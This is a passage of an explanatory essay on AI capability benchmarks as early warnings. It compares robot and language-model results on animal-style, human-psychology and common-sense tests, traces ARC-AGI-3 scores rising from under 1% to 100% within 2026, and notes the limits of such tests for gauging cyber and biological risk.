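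The robot results support fairly well the idea that physical skills progress separately from other abilities. In the same month that one kind of AI system was solving open problems in mathematics, another couldn't take an object out of a drawer. But physical skills also progress at different rates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes robots as struggling in unstructured environments, with the notable exception of self-driving vehicles, which have already reached mass deployment. Robot arms were still failing to find a ball under a mug when those vehicles arrived on the roads. All five of Guru and colleagues' policies had their final training on the same collection of robot recordings, which contains few scenes like the drawer and mug tests, so more varied recordings might raise the scores quickly.

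### Scales that use people as the reference

People are a more obvious reference than animals for tracking progress toward human-level AI. Google DeepMind took this approach in March 2026. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) describes its framework, which divides general intelligence into ten abilities, including perception, learning, memory and social cognition. Evaluators would give AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same set of many tasks for each ability, then find where each system falls in the range of human scores. They would keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them.

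This avoids several problems of comparing models with rats. Adults can take the same test as the model on the same screen, and the full range of their scores is more informative than an estimated average. The approach also still covers something animal researchers study, because one of the ten abilities, executive functions, includes inhibition, which the cylinder task was designed to test. For early warning, though, a threshold within the human range comes late. A system at the median has already caught up with half of all adults, and how much time remains after that depends on how far apart ordinary and exceptional people are, which is disputed.

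Ten human abilities may also not be the right ten for a machine. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 language models with downloadable weights on text versions of 13 experiments from human psychology, grouped under headings such as working memory and cognitive control. If the headings described the models well, a model's results on some memory tasks should help to predict its results on another. When Hou and colleagues checked this on families of models they had left out of the calculation, the headings gave no reliable advantage over random groupings of the same tasks. A profile of ten scores could therefore miss how a model's strengths are related.

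Models can also match people's scores without behaving like people. In one of the experiments, the subject sees a series of letters and has to say whether each matches the one two places earlier. People wrongly reported a match for 7% of ordinary non-matching letters, and the models did so for 33%. In a text version of the Stroop task, where a colour word such as "red" comes with a label for a different colour, conflict between the two lowered people's accuracy from 98% to 93% and the models' from 93% to 56%. On a test of withholding a response, perhaps the closest of the 13 to the cylinder task, the models made errors on 25% of the trials that called for restraint and people on 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

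The most useful result for a scale of progress is that the models' task scores shared a dimension closely tied to model size. Performance on human tasks therefore rises with scale, at least among these models. But larger models didn't consistently behave more like people, so a warning based on how much a model behaves like a person might miss steady gains in capability. Hou and colleagues left out the leading companies' closed models, so they can't say how those would have behaved.

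Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did include such models in *COGGYM*. They converted 258 experiments on human common sense, from 100 published papers, into a form that both people and AI models can take. They tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The score, R², is the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's. For comparison, they measured how well one half of the human participants agreed with the other half.

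| Material | Best model | Agreement between halves of the human group |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Newer and larger models did better, but their scores rose much more slowly than on tests of mathematics, science and coding. This appears to be the same pattern as in the rodent table, with ordinary judgement lagging behind formal reasoning, but in a far larger sample. If so, common-sense scores give poor early warning of progress in mathematics and code, because they rise after that progress has happened.

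The comparison with mathematics exams needs care because many of these questions have no correct answer, such as who deserves the blame when several people contributed to an accident. R² measures how closely a model's answers match people's, so a model that predicted the path of a ball better than people do could score lower. A rise of 0.1 in R² also has no natural equivalent in percentage points on a mathematics exam, so whether progress is "slower" depends partly on the units. The finding that models remain far from human judgements is much more secure because it doesn't depend on this comparison.

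### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Even a good test can give early warning only while its scores are changing. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how short that period can be. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. This is about as close as any test designed for people and AI comes to putting a rat in an unfamiliar box. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation.

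The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to the verified results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

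Annual testing could have missed the entire rise in scores. In March the test couldn't separate the leading models because they all scored at the bottom, and by November their scores were too high for it to measure further improvement, at least on the adapted set-up. The choice of set-up matters as much here as the choice of display did for the rodent tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra reaches a 90% warning threshold on one set-up and falls well short of it on the other, so a government that tied a rule to that threshold without specifying the set-up could face legal disputes over which one applied.

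Evaluators can learn from how a model fails even when scores are near zero. ARC Prize records every game along with the model's written reasoning. For its analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, it wrote out a correct strategy for each game and used AI coding tools to find where the models' reasoning departed from it. A model that works out a game's rules but not its goal is closer to success than one that works out neither, although both score zero. Animal researchers also learned from failures when they went back to the videos of parrots bumping into tubes.

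Direct measures of capability also have upper limits. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The freelance projects can still register a lot of improvement. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of them, and Scale Labs lists scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Which warnings are still possible?

The best remaining use of animal tasks as an early warning is in testing robots. Robots score near zero on them, the tasks resemble work that people would pay for, and a robot that could find hidden things in an unfamiliar kitchen would be able to do more than today's robots can. Evaluators could set a threshold now, say 50% on closed containers, and record when each new policy crosses it. They would need fresh scenes for every round, easy versions to identify failures caused by poor grip, and a rule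 against training on the same scene generators. No robot policy has yet crossed such a threshold, so it is unknown whether a crossing would come before or after robots became widely useful.

Learning without instructions is another possible early warning, and animal tasks suit it because rats learn them without a written explanation. A model that mastered an unfamiliar apparatus from reward alone might also pick up skills that nobody has written down. The text mazes could test this only if their goal symbols were removed and they no longer resembled textbook experiments. But scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models can already learn simple on-screen games without instructions, so that warning has already come. Further warning could come from learning that takes days or has to work in a noisy physical setting, where mice and rats are still useful comparisons.

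Animal tasks don't test for the risks that most concern AI companies' safety teams. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the family as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none as reaching that level in AI self-improvement. Tasks with mazes, levers or transparent tubes require no knowledge of software flaws or pathogens. A model could gain that knowledge without raising its animal-task scores, and it could give dangerous advice without a body, a camera or the ability to track a hidden object. For these risks, evaluators have to test the dangerous skill itself or the smaller skills that make it up.
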